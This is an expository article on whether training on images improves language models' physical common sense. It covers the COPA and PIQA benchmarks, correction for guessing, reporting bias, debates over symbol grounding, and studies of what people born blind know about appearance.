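# Physical common sense in language-only and image-trained AI models

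## What everyday physical questions test, and how models learn from text or images

Physical common sense is everyday knowledge of how objects, materials and forces behave, which people use without calculation. It includes knowing how honey pours, what a shelf will hold, and why a plastic bag won't dry a floor. Bisk, Zellers and colleagues note in *PIQA* (2019) that children begin to sort objects by their physical properties before they learn to talk.

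AI researchers have wanted machines to have physical common sense since the field began. Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele (2012), in *SemEval-2012 Task 7*, describe slow progress during the long period when expert logicians wrote theories of the everyday world by hand. Today's systems learn from data instead. A text-only model learns only from text, while a vision-language model also learns from images or video and can take them as input alongside text. Researchers disagree about whether learning from images improves physical common sense, partly because they use the phrase for several different abilities.

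A simple question of physical common sense might be whether a wet sponge weighs more than a dry one. Cause-and-effect questions are about what caused an event or what resulted from it, such as where a helium balloon goes when a child lets go of it. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if one thing had been different. For example, a plate slid off the counter and broke on the tiles. Would it have broken if a thick rug had covered them? Answering requires keeping the plate and the drop the same and changing only the floor. The computer scientist Judea Pearl places counterfactuals on the highest of three levels of causal question.

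### How a model learns from text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the loss slightly smaller, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

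If a model trained to predict the next word in text learns that glasses break, it does so because people have written "shattered" after "the glass fell" more often than "bounced", and learning whatever helps predict such sentences lowers its loss. This method has a known weakness with opposites, which appear in similar contexts. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from BERT, a small text-only model from 2018 that predicts hidden words rather than the next one. When BERT had to fill in the blank in a sentence about hummingbirds being the (blank) birds in the world, it gave "largest" a probability of 0.47 and "smallest" 0.13.

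### How a model learns from images

Developers have two main ways to make a vision-language model. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, call late fusion the dominant one. In late fusion, developers start with a text-only language model and an image encoder, both already trained. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numerical vectors, and a small network called the projection layer converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for its tokens. The developers then train the combined system further on pictures paired with text.

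How much this changes the language model depends on which parts the developers allow to change. In the basic version, which *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) illustrates with the LLaVA family of models, developers freeze both the language model and the encoder during this stage and train only the thin connector. This keeps training simple, but the encoder cannot adapt to the language model. A model trained no further would answer a question in words exactly as the original text-only model does, because its language parameters are the same. Image training can improve these answers only if it changes the parameters that produce them.

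Native multimodal training trains a single model from scratch on text and images together. *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that cuts each image into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and places the vectors in sequence among the text tokens. The model learns to predict the next token, as a text-only model does, but the loss is computed only on text tokens, so the model never has to predict any part of a picture. A picture therefore affects training only by helping the model predict the nearby words. If the words around photographs of glasses seldom mention that an overhanging glass will fall, training does little to connect the photographs with falling.

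"Late fusion" can refer to a model's architecture or to the order of its training. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, use it for an architecture in which a separate encoder processes the image before the language part receives it. They trained 457 models in all, including some of this design trained from scratch, and found no inherent advantage in the separate encoder. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, use the term in its more common sense, for training on text first and images later.

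Liew and colleagues also measured how much training on text helps a model predict image captions, and the reverse. In their main experiments, on a model of 300 million parameters, a token of plain text was worth only about 0.013 of a caption token for predicting captions, while a caption token was worth about 0.44 of a text token for predicting text. With a fixed amount of data, mixing in images from the start preserved text performance better, while adding them late gave lower loss on captions, though that advantage shrank as models grew. These results come from models of at most 3.5 billion parameters, and a lower loss on captions does not show that a model knows what a bumped glass will do. Still, they give a reason not to assume that whatever a model learns from captioned pictures will carry over fully to its handling of text. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes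 a shift across the field towards mixing in images from the start, and names Llama 4 and Gemini as examples.

### Two tests in words

COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, tests causal common sense. Each question gives a premise and two alternatives, and the task is to pick the more likely cause or result. In one example from the test's official page, Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, the premise is "I tipped the bottle," and the two possible results are "The liquid in the bottle froze" and "The liquid in the bottle poured out."

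The questions ask for the likelier alternative because the premise does not logically settle the answer. A man who loses his balance on a ladder could climb up it next, but readers pick the alternative in which he falls off. To make sure that people agree on the answers, the test's makers had two raters answer all 1,000 questions and replaced the 26 on which the raters differed. Half of the questions are for developing programs and half are for testing them. Gordon and colleagues reported in 2012 that the best programs scored about 65%, against 99% for people. Those programs counted how often words from the premise and the alternatives occurred near each other in large collections of text, and Gordon and colleagues doubted that such collections could readily supply the knowledge the questions require. Language models have long since outscored those programs, but the doubt is an early form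 of the present dispute.

Each question in PIQA (Physical Interaction: Question Answering) gives a household goal and two possible solutions, only one of which would work. For the goal of making an outdoor pillow, one solution is "Blow into a tin can and tie with rubber band", and the other replaces the tin can with a trash bag.

Bisk and colleagues collected the items by showing paid annotators pages from instructables.com, a website of craft and repair instructions. The pages were meant to get people thinking beyond the forks and hammers that came to mind without prompting. Each annotator wrote a goal, a solution, and a "trick", a similar solution that fails, often for a subtle reason. In roughly 60% of the items, the two solutions differ by only one or two words. The researchers then trained BERT on 5,000 examples and used its internal representations to filter the rest. They discarded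 questions that simple classifiers could answer from those representations, because the writing style might have revealed the answer. More than 16,000 questions remained for training, with about 2,000 for development and 3,000 for testing.

People scored 94.9% on PIQA, while the best model of 2019, the text-only RoBERTa, scored 77.1%. When the two answer choices differed by one word, RoBERTa was right 90% of the time if that word was "spoon" and 75% if it was "water", which has many more uses and properties.

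COPA and PIQA don't test only physical knowledge. COPA includes questions about neighbours answering the door, and some PIQA items have two workable answers, one of which is just more convenient. None of the sample items in either test asks what would have happened if something had been different, so a high score is little evidence that a model can answer counterfactual questions.

### Learning from images and answering from images

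COPA and PIQA use no pictures, so they can help test whether training on images improves a model's answers to questions posed in words. In *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?*, Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2021) examined this question. Grounding means linking words to what they refer to, through perception or action. Nobody disputes that a model needs it to answer questions about a photograph, but Yun and colleagues asked whether it also helps on text-only tasks, such as the PIQA item on whether to remove the gloss from furniture with steel wool or a cotton ball.

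A test that shows a model the scene cannot determine whether image training improves on text training because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the test depends on visual input that a text-only model cannot take. Comparing the two kinds of training requires giving both models the same text.

A full glass stands with half its base over the edge of a table, and someone bumps the table. A test question might ask whether the glass falls and spills or slides back towards the middle. The tester can describe all the relevant facts in writing, or show a picture and say only that someone bumps the table, so that the model has to get the glass's position from the picture. A text-only model can still take part if somebody first writes a caption for the picture, but a caption such as "a glass of water on a wooden table" may be accurate and still omit that the glass is partly over the edge.

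That makes four combinations of model and input, and six comparisons between them.

| Comparison | What differs | What a difference in score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only model with description; vision-language model with description | Training | Whether image training changed the handling of words, if the models are otherwise alike |
| Vision-language model with description; same model with picture | Input | What it costs the model to get the facts by looking |
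| Text-only model with description; same model with caption | Wording | What the caption left out or got wrong |
| Text-only model with caption; vision-language model with picture | Training and input | Whether direct sight beats a second-hand account in practice, though not why |
| Text-only model with caption; vision-language model with description | Training and wording | Very little, since fuller wording could account for all of it |
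| Text-only model with description; vision-language model with picture | Training and input | Very little, since trouble with looking can hide a benefit of image training |

People often make the comparison in the last row, but it is misleading. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, though it uses abstract path-finding puzzles on a grid rather than everyday physics. The text-only model Qwen3-32B solved 10.6% of the puzzles from text. Its vision-language relative, Qwen3-VL-32B, solved 10.2% from the same text and 2.8% when it also received a picture of the puzzle. Image training therefore made almost no difference to how the model handled the text, while adding the picture lowered its score almost to the 2.4% that random moves achieve. Comparing only the 10.6% with the 2.8% would wrongly suggest that image training had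 badly damaged the model's reasoning.

*Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) reports the same pattern in an experiment that gave models identical problems as text and as an image containing only that text. Every model did worse with the image.

A drop of this kind has at least two possible causes. The model may fail to make out what is in the picture, or it may make it out and then fail to use it. Weng, Webb and colleagues (2025) used captions to separate these causes in *Caption This, Reason That*. They asked the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B where objects stood in simple scenes. It got 44% right from the pictures, 73% when the researchers replaced the pictures with captions the model had written beforehand, and 99% with true captions. The gap between 73% and 99% reflects mistakes in the model's captions. The gain from 44% to 73% came from captions containing only information the model had taken from the same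 pictures. Weng and colleagues conclude that the model often has the visual information but doesn't use it to answer the question. However, the researchers had asked for each object's category and location in the captions, which told the model what to look for. Someone captioning the glass would already have to know that the overhang mattered.

When the request brings out the right facts, a text-only model can do well on visual problems by working from captions. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a text-only reasoning model that scored above 75% on a set of such problems using captions written by larger vision-language models. Such a result reflects the model's reasoning and the captions it received, so it doesn't show that the model itself can notice a glass near an edge.

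### Correcting for guesses

A score of 75% sounds like three-quarters of the way to perfect. On a test with two options it is halfway, because blind guessing already earns 50%. The usual correction is

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

which for 75% on a two-option test gives (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5. The formula comes from a simple picture of the test-taker. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, with a probability *c* of guessing right. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, and solving for *k* gives the expression above.

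On this scale, the COPA programs of 2012, which scored about 65%, had come roughly 30% of the way from guessing to perfect. RoBERTa's 77.1% on PIQA becomes 54%, and the human 94.9% becomes 90%. The correction matters most when comparing tests with different numbers of options. A raw score of 75% becomes 67% with four options but 50% with two, so equal raw scores do not mean equal ability. The correction also doubles every difference on a two-option test, so a raw gain of two points from image training becomes a gain of four.

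Real models seldom guess blindly, so the formula's assumption that they do is too simple. A model that favours the more familiar phrase will beat chance without using any physics. On questions whose wrong answers sound natural, the same habit can push it below chance, making the corrected score negative.

### Three views

Some researchers think models need images because text leaves out what everyone can see. People tend to write down what is unusual and skip the obvious, which is called reporting bias. Others think text contains enough indirect evidence for a capable model to work out most everyday physics. Still others think captioned still pictures are nearly as inadequate as text, and that models must learn from motion and action, by predicting how a scene will change or by changing it themselves.

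## The view that text leaves out what everyone can see

Researchers who think models need images make two arguments, which are easy to confuse. The first, about reference, is that a system trained only on words has nothing to connect them to. The second, about content, is that reporting bias keeps the facts themselves out of text. A model could have one problem without the other. For example, someone who memorised a glassmaker's manual in a language they couldn't understand would hold plenty of facts about glass without knowing that they were about glass.

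### Words defined by other words

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone who speaks no Chinese tries to learn it from a Chinese dictionary alone. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, never to an actual cup or horse. Harnad concluded that some words must get their meaning from something other than words, such as seeing and handling the things they name.

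Bender and Koller (2020) apply this problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They call what a speaker wants to get across a communicative intent, and intents are usually about things outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) that match an expression e with an intent i that people can use it to convey. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. A text-only model's training data contain only expressions, and they argue that expressions alone, however many, do not show which intents they convey.

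They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks how it went. The octopus can't build the catapult because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It may notice that B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!" and send that. A may well be satisfied, because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller think the octopus must fail here, because it would have to match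 words to real things as well as reason about them.

They gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a text-only model from 2019, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" When they reworded the request as a story in which a survivalist gives advice, one completion included advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store.

The story claims both that the octopus can't pick a coconut out of a pile and that its advice about bears must be bad. If meaning is a link to things outside language, only the first claim follows. Advice consists of words, so a model trained on enough text about sticks, knots and bears might give good advice without being able to recognise any of them. Whether it does has to be tested, and one such prediction has already failed. Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". Its completions gave seven, six, ten and five, and one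 contained no number. They argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model, but later text-only models do such sums easily.

Bender and Koller narrow their argument further in their replies to objections. They accept that a large collection of computer code would include unit tests, which pair a program's input with its expected output, and that a learner able to recognise these tests might learn what the code means. A repair forum is a little like that. When one person suggests a glue and another reports that it held, their posts link an action to its result, though still in words. Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on English text and on photographs, with nothing connecting the two. They expect it to fail when asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. On their account, images help only if something in the training ties them to the words.

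### Levels of experience

Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) make a more gradual version of the argument in *Experience Grounds Language*. They describe five "World Scopes", each wider than the last: a small curated collection of text, the text of the internet, perception, action in the world, and social life. They thought most language research was still at the second.

One of their examples is the question of whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A learner trained on a small collection of text may know only that all three words are nouns for things people can hold. Internet text may add that oranges and baseballs roll. A learner that can see may notice how much each one deforms when squeezed, but is likely to misjudge the force. A learner that has handled them knows that an orange is similar to a baseball in weight and texture, and that it has a peel and squashes like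 a banana.

Bisk and colleagues call perception "the foremost source of reporting bias", because people don't write down what they assume others can also see and hear. They also thought that training on more text was bringing diminishing returns. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of 1.5 billion, 8.3 billion and 17 billion parameters all scored below 68%. GPT-3, with 175 billion, gained eight points and still missed about a quarter of the items. This slowdown was weak evidence even then, because one test can't show what text lacks. Text-only models also went on improving.

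### The pushed table

In an early 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the best-known example of a fact that text is supposed to lack. If you put an object on a table and push the table, everyone knows that the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so a language model trained on text would never learn it, however powerful it became.

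GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could already answer questions of this kind, and current models answer them easily. This counts against LeCun's prediction, but it doesn't settle whether models can learn such things from text alone. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on images, and once the interview was transcribed, at least one text explained what happens to the object.

LeCun also has a broader argument that doesn't depend on the table. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, and that a four-year-old has therefore taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes by sight, which works out to nine or ten hours of looking a day. He compared this with 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. The child has received fifty times as much data, and LeCun infers that most human knowledge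 comes from observing and interacting with the world.

Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, though. A child sees nearly the same thing from one moment to the next, and people born blind learn a good deal about the visible world without any visual data. The comparison also gives little support for training on captioned photographs, which are neither continuous nor interactive. LeCun himself is pursuing world models instead, which predict how a scene will change over time or after an action. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds them.

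### How word counts go wrong

Hypothetical numbers can illustrate the argument about content. Suppose people write about 1,000 bananas, of which 900 are yellow and 100 are green. Because readers expect bananas to be yellow, writers mention the colour of only one yellow banana in fifty, which gives 18 mentions of "yellow banana". Green bananas are more worth remarking on, so writers mention the colour of four in five, which gives 80 mentions of "green banana". A learner estimating colour from these counts would put the share of green bananas at 80 out of 98, or 82%, when the true share is 10%.

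In general, if *p* is the share of bananas that have a colour and *r* is the rate at which writers mention it, the share of green in the text is

*p*(green) × *r*(green) / [*p*(green) × *r*(green) + *p*(yellow) × *r*(yellow)]

In this example, yellow bananas outnumber green ones by 9 to 1, but writers are 40 times as likely to mention the colour of a green one, so green is mentioned more often than yellow. Collecting more text of the same kind doesn't help. With ten times as many bananas, 800 of the 980 colour mentions would be green, which is still 82%.

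These numbers are invented, but the real ones are close. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. That makes it 4.32 times as frequent, or 81% of all uses of the two phrases.

The same thing happens with events. In 2013, Jonathan Gordon (not the Gordon who made COPA) and Van Durme used counts from about a trillion words of web text in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times, so a learner that treated these counts as real frequencies would infer that people murder nearly four times as often as they breathe. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often per mile as aeroplanes, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle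 crashes.

Gordon and Van Durme also list facts that people hardly ever state, such as that solid objects tend to keep their shape and colour, and that nobody can grab something out of reach or walk through a wall. People may be born with such knowledge or pick it up by handling things before they can talk. The near absence of these facts from text is a worse problem than a skewed count.

### A test with colours

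Paik and colleagues used colour to test whether language models inherit the bias. They showed online workers the names of 521 common objects and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how often each object comes in each of eleven basic colours. They included spinach in every batch as a check and rejected any batch in which it wasn't mostly green. They converted the ratings into shares, so that lemons, for example, were 73% yellow. They sorted the objects into 198 with one typical colour (such as carrots), 208 with a few (such as apples), and 115 that could be almost any colour (such as shirts).

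They expected the bias to be worst for objects with one typical colour, since readers will assume that colour. As expected, only 5.6% of mentions of these objects in the book collection included a colour, compared with 20.3% for objects like shirts.

The researchers then gave 14 text-only models sentences such as "Most bananas are" with the colour missing. They tried several wordings and kept the best result for each object. Even so, the best model, a version of RoBERTa, picked the right colour for only 42.9% of the one-colour objects. Choosing the colour that most often came before the object's name in the book collection was right for 43.9%. The models' rankings of colours for these objects matched the phrase counts more closely than people's judgments, with average correlations of 63 and 40 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

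This is good evidence that models of that period reflected the text where it differed from reality, but much weaker evidence that models do worst on obvious facts. The correlation with people's judgments was 40 for objects with one typical colour and 43 for objects of almost any colour, a small difference given how widely individual objects varied.

Paik and colleagues also tested CLIP, a vision-language model that learns to match pictures with captions. CLIP doesn't predict words, so they trained a small network to predict colours from its internal representation of a phrase such as "a photo of an apple", without any picture. They did the same with the text-only models. After training on 311 objects, the network's predictions had a correlation of 63.9 with people's judgments using CLIP, against 54.9 using RoBERTa and 54.0 using GPT-2. With only 13 training objects, CLIP led RoBERTa by less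 than three points. CLIP also learned from captions rather than books or web pages, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the pictures from that of the captions.

The images themselves hold better information about colour than text does. In *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) counted the colours given for objects in people's labels for photographs and in Wikipedia. The most common colour was right for 80.2% of one-colour objects using the photograph labels and 35.5% using Wikipedia.

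Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits text-only training, but within a year results from larger text-only models had undermined that conclusion for colour. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the test on models of up to 540 billion parameters, compared with at most 1.5 billion in the earlier study. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest version of GPT-3 picked the right colour for 82.3% of the one-colour objects and Google's PaLM for 80.8%. Without examples, they scored 71.2% and 53.0%. The smallest GPT-3 scored about 20% either way.

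As the models grew, their answers moved closer to people's judgments, while their agreement with the phrase counts levelled off or fell. Liu and colleagues looked at ten of PaLM's mistakes and judged only one clear-cut, its answer that picnic baskets are red. They couldn't tell how the models had come to match people's judgments more closely. Large models may infer typical colours from indirect evidence, or they may have memorised longer passages that state them, which a count of neighbouring words would miss. In either case, the information was in the text, but extracting it took a bigger model.

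### What people imply without stating

Gordon and Van Durme had pointed to this solution in the same work that described the problem. People seldom write that dropped glasses break, but they do write "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", and the "but" shows that they expected it to break. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "The tree had no branches" is worth writing only because trees usually have some.

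The same approach can apply to LeCun's table example. In one party trick, someone whips a tablecloth out from under the dishes. Descriptions of the trick treat it as remarkable that the dishes stay put, which makes sense only if things usually move along with what they rest on.

A language model can use such evidence because it predicts each word from the whole passage before it, including the "but", while a program that counts pairs of neighbouring words can't. So a bias in frequencies doesn't show that the information is absent. To show that it is absent, someone would have to establish that no combination of sentences implies the fact, and nobody has done that for the pushed table.

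Indirect evidence still has limits. As Gordon and Van Durme note, "Molly handed me a blue pencil" suggests that pencils are not always blue but doesn't give their usual colour. Matters of degree are probably even harder to infer from text. Many sentences imply that a glass near the edge of a table is at risk, but few indicate how much of its base can hang over before it tips.

### Captions leave things out too

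If people leave out the obvious when they write, they probably also leave it out when they caption photographs. Hardly anyone captioning a picture of a boy throwing a ball would write that the ball will come down again. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) checked the captions that developers use to train vision-language models for four things that people tend to leave out: where objects are in relation to one another, how many there are, what is not the case, and what comes before or after.

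An estimated 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, actually describe a spatial relation, and 0.2% describe a temporal one. COCO, a smaller collection, has even fewer temporal captions, partly because its creators told caption writers not to describe what might have happened in the past or future.

Kamath and colleagues then asked people to caption 100 COCO photographs under different instructions. Under COCO's own instructions, people included something about before or after in 2 of the 100 captions. When the instructions asked for it, they did so in 44. Asking only for longer captions had no such effect. Evidently people can describe these things but leave them out because they see no need to mention them.

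The omission appears to affect what models learn. Models trained on LAION scored between 52% and 59% when shown a picture and asked to choose between a "before" caption and an "after" caption, a task on which guessing would score 50%. More training images and larger models did not help. However, OpenAI's o1, whose training data are not public, scored 97%, so learning from images does not inevitably produce this weakness. These tests also require a model to interpret a picture, so a low score doesn't show how well it would do with words alone.

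This matters most for models whose training scores them only on the words around a picture. Colour is easier to learn from images. A caption that says only "banana" still comes with a picture of something yellow, and the colour can help a model such as CLIP tell matching pictures from mismatched ones. But a single photograph of a ball in the air doesn't show it coming down. The study of colours therefore tested something that images teach well, and a gain there is a poor guide to how much images help with everyday cause and effect.

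### What the view predicts

If the view is right, training on images should improve answers to questions asked in words, and the improvement should be largest for facts that people rarely write down. Bisk and colleagues expected images to help most in unfamiliar situations, such as judging whether a particular car will fit through a particular tunnel. They thought a model trained only by observation would probably still be unable to determine whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes the better frisbee, because it has never thrown one.

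The findings on captions show that the fact also has to be visible in the training images, and that the training has to give the model some reason to use it. Image training should therefore help with the usual colour of a banana, but do little for the boiling point of water, which text often states and photographs don't show. The overhanging glass is an intermediate case. People rarely write down how far a glass can hang over an edge before it falls, but photographs of tables show many glasses near an edge that have not fallen.

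The view has a stronger and a weaker version, which differ on how model size should matter. In the stronger version, text lacks some facts entirely, so a text-only model of any size should keep missing them and the advantage of image training should last. In the weaker version, text contains little evidence of these facts, and images are a quicker way to learn them. The advantage should then shrink as text-only models get better at using indirect evidence. The results on colour fit the weaker version.

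## The view that text carries enough

Researchers who think text is enough accept that people leave obvious facts out of their writing, but argue that physical events affect so much of what people do write that a capable model can infer most of what is missing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed agreed with a broader claim, that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

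### Why predicting words might teach physics

Suppose that in a story Anna knocks a tumbler off the kitchen counter, and the next sentence begins "She bent down and picked up the". The next word is probably "pieces" if the tumbler was glass and the floor was stone, but "tumbler" if the tumbler was plastic. A model that ignores the material must give "pieces" the same probability in both stories, perhaps 0.3. A model that takes the material into account might give it 0.7 in the glass story, which cuts the loss on that word from 1.2 to 0.36. Because training reduces loss, it pushes the model towards taking the material into account.

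A model could also lower its loss by memorising stories, but that soon becomes impractical. With 50 kinds of object, 20 kinds of floor and 10 heights, there are 10,000 combinations, and nobody has written about most of them. A model could instead store 80 values, covering how fragile each object is, how hard each floor is and how much each height matters, and a rule for combining them. This would also work for combinations absent from its training text.

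Piantadosi and Hill (2022) make a general version of this argument in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. People use their concepts when they write, so text contains clues to how those concepts relate to one another. Similarly, someone can work out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, because gravity causes that movement.

Piantadosi and Hill also compare text to a partial record of a physical system. A pendulum's state at any moment consists of its position and speed, but someone who records only the position can work out the speed by comparing successive positions. In 1980 the physicist Norman Packard and colleagues showed that a single series of measurements can sometimes reveal the structure of a much more complicated system. Piantadosi and Hill infer that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can extract from text. However, they don't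 prove that text contains enough. The pendulum's speed can be recovered because it affects later positions, and a physical fact could likewise be recovered from text only if it affects what people write.

AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that a network can learn about things absent from its training data. Piantadosi and Hill note that its training data included no zinc ions, yet it often arranges parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs.

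Another limit of the argument is that training rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. The model also has to learn that cartoon characters who run off a cliff hang in the air until they look down. It can often tell a cartoon from an accident report by the surrounding words, but nothing in the training labels the accident report as real.

Science writing covers some of what everyday writing leaves out. Physics textbooks explain that an object tips once its centre of mass is past the edge of the surface it stands on. An ordinary upright glass on a table therefore tips when about half its base is over the edge. A model that has learned the rule could work this out if it recognises that the rule applies.

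### Replies to the octopus

Piantadosi and Hill also answer Bender and Koller's argument that words mean nothing to a system that can't connect them to things. They think a word's meaning comes mainly from its conceptual role, which is how its concept relates to other concepts. A postage stamp could be made of clear glass, or be a pheromone used by intelligent ants, and it would still be a stamp because of its connection to payment, letters and delivery. A model can learn those connections from text.

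On this account, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like but may know a good deal else about coconuts, just as people who have never heard of H₂O can know a good deal about water. Piantadosi and Hill treat the link to real objects as one part of meaning, which matters for only some concepts. They concede that models trained on several kinds of data match human judgments better than text-only models do, and that language models make more errors than people in hypothetical and counterfactual reasoning.

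Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, describes a second reply. Her readers have never met her grandmother, Jean Pavlick, but they can refer to her because they learned the name from someone who has. In the same way, a model may be able to use "red" or "soft" to refer to real properties because it learned the words from people who have seen and felt things.

Pavlick doesn't claim that these replies settle the matter, and she thinks researchers should look at how models represent concepts. In one experiment, she and a colleague gave language models examples of colour names matched to numerical colour codes. After seeing the primary and secondary colours and 54 shades of pink and red, the largest models could often name distant colours such as navy, though they were far from perfect. The models had evidently learned from text how colours relate to one another,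 and needed only these examples to connect them to the codes.

In another experiment, Pavlick's group connected a text-only model to an image encoder that had learned without any language, training only a linear conversion between the two. The text-only model then produced roughly correct captions, for example calling a tennis racket a baseball bat. This suggests that what the model had learned from text bore some resemblance to how the objects look.

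### What people born blind know

People born blind offer a different test of how much language can teach about the visible world. The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person who heard that marigolds are yellow might suppose "yellow" to be a texture. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 adults born blind with 20 sighted adults. Both groups sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour.

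The researchers then compared how often each group put a given pair of animals in the same pile. They also measured how easy each property was to describe, using an index that is higher when sighted people describe their piles in few words and agree on which words to use.

| Property | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How easy sighted people found it to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
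| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted people agreed least about colour. Sighted people made piles of white, pink or grey animals, and the blind group made no such piles. Colour is the easiest of the three to put into words, so the two groups should have agreed most about it if blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions.

Kim and colleagues think that blind people work out most of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers. But polar bears, swans and sheep are all white, so an animal's kind is a poor guide to its colour.

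The mistakes fit this explanation. About half of the blind participants thought hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while most sighted participants chose the parrot. In one case, inference was more accurate than sight. Most blind participants said that sharks have scales, as fish usually do, while most sighted participants said that they have skin. Sharks have scales that are too fine to see easily.

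This lends some support to the view that text is enough, because much of everyday physics can also be inferred from the kind of thing an object is. Whether something breaks when it falls depends largely on what it is made of, so a learner that knows an unfamiliar ornament is porcelain can make a good guess about whether it would break. Animal colours are harder to infer, so they are a poor guide to the rest of physical knowledge.

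The comparison between blind people and text-only models has a serious limit, though, because blind people can touch things. Locke argued that a blind person who had felt other shapes could learn a statue's shape from a description, but not its colour. Kim and colleagues could not fully rule out that explanation for their results, because all of their participants had felt the shapes and textures of other objects, even though few had handled an elephant.

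*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, a study in which people silently acted out words, also suggests that touch matters. Blind participants gestured less often than sighted participants for animals and for objects too large to handle, but just as often for objects that people can pick up. Blind people also drop cups, pour water and bump into tables, so their knowledge of falling and spilling is weak evidence of what language alone can teach.

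In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. All three gave higher numbers for objects whose colours serve a purpose, such as a fairy tale book, than for others, such as an instruction manual. One blind participant explained that "colors grab a kid's attention."

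Individual blind participants' estimates correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59 on average, and individual sighted participants' estimates did so at 0.72. GPT-4's estimates correlated with those of either group at 0.5 on average, so it matched people less closely than they matched one another. The experiment may not show what a model can learn from text alone. Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, and it accepted only text, but OpenAI introduced GPT-4 as a model that could also take images.

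### PIQA scores since 2019

The text-only models of 2019 and the years just after provide a cleaner test. Bisk and colleagues trained each model on PIQA's training questions before testing it. RoBERTa scored 77.1%, OpenAI's original GPT scored 69.2%, and BERT scored 66.8%. The researchers had used BERT to filter the questions.

In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3, a text-only model, scored 82.8% on PIQA with only a few worked examples in its prompt. In 2021 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI reported 90.1% for Unicorn, a text-only model with 11 billion parameters that they had trained on six tests of common sense, including PIQA. After correction for guessing, the best text-only score rose from 54% to 80% in about two years, compared with 90% for people.

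The remaining gap of about five points is hard to interpret. The human score of 94.9% comes from a majority vote among annotators who scored at least 90% on a qualifying test, so a typical person would probably score lower. Some of RoBERTa's apparent mistakes were correct, though the researchers could confirm this only by searching the web. Bisk and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect that models trained on web pages would eventually outscore people.

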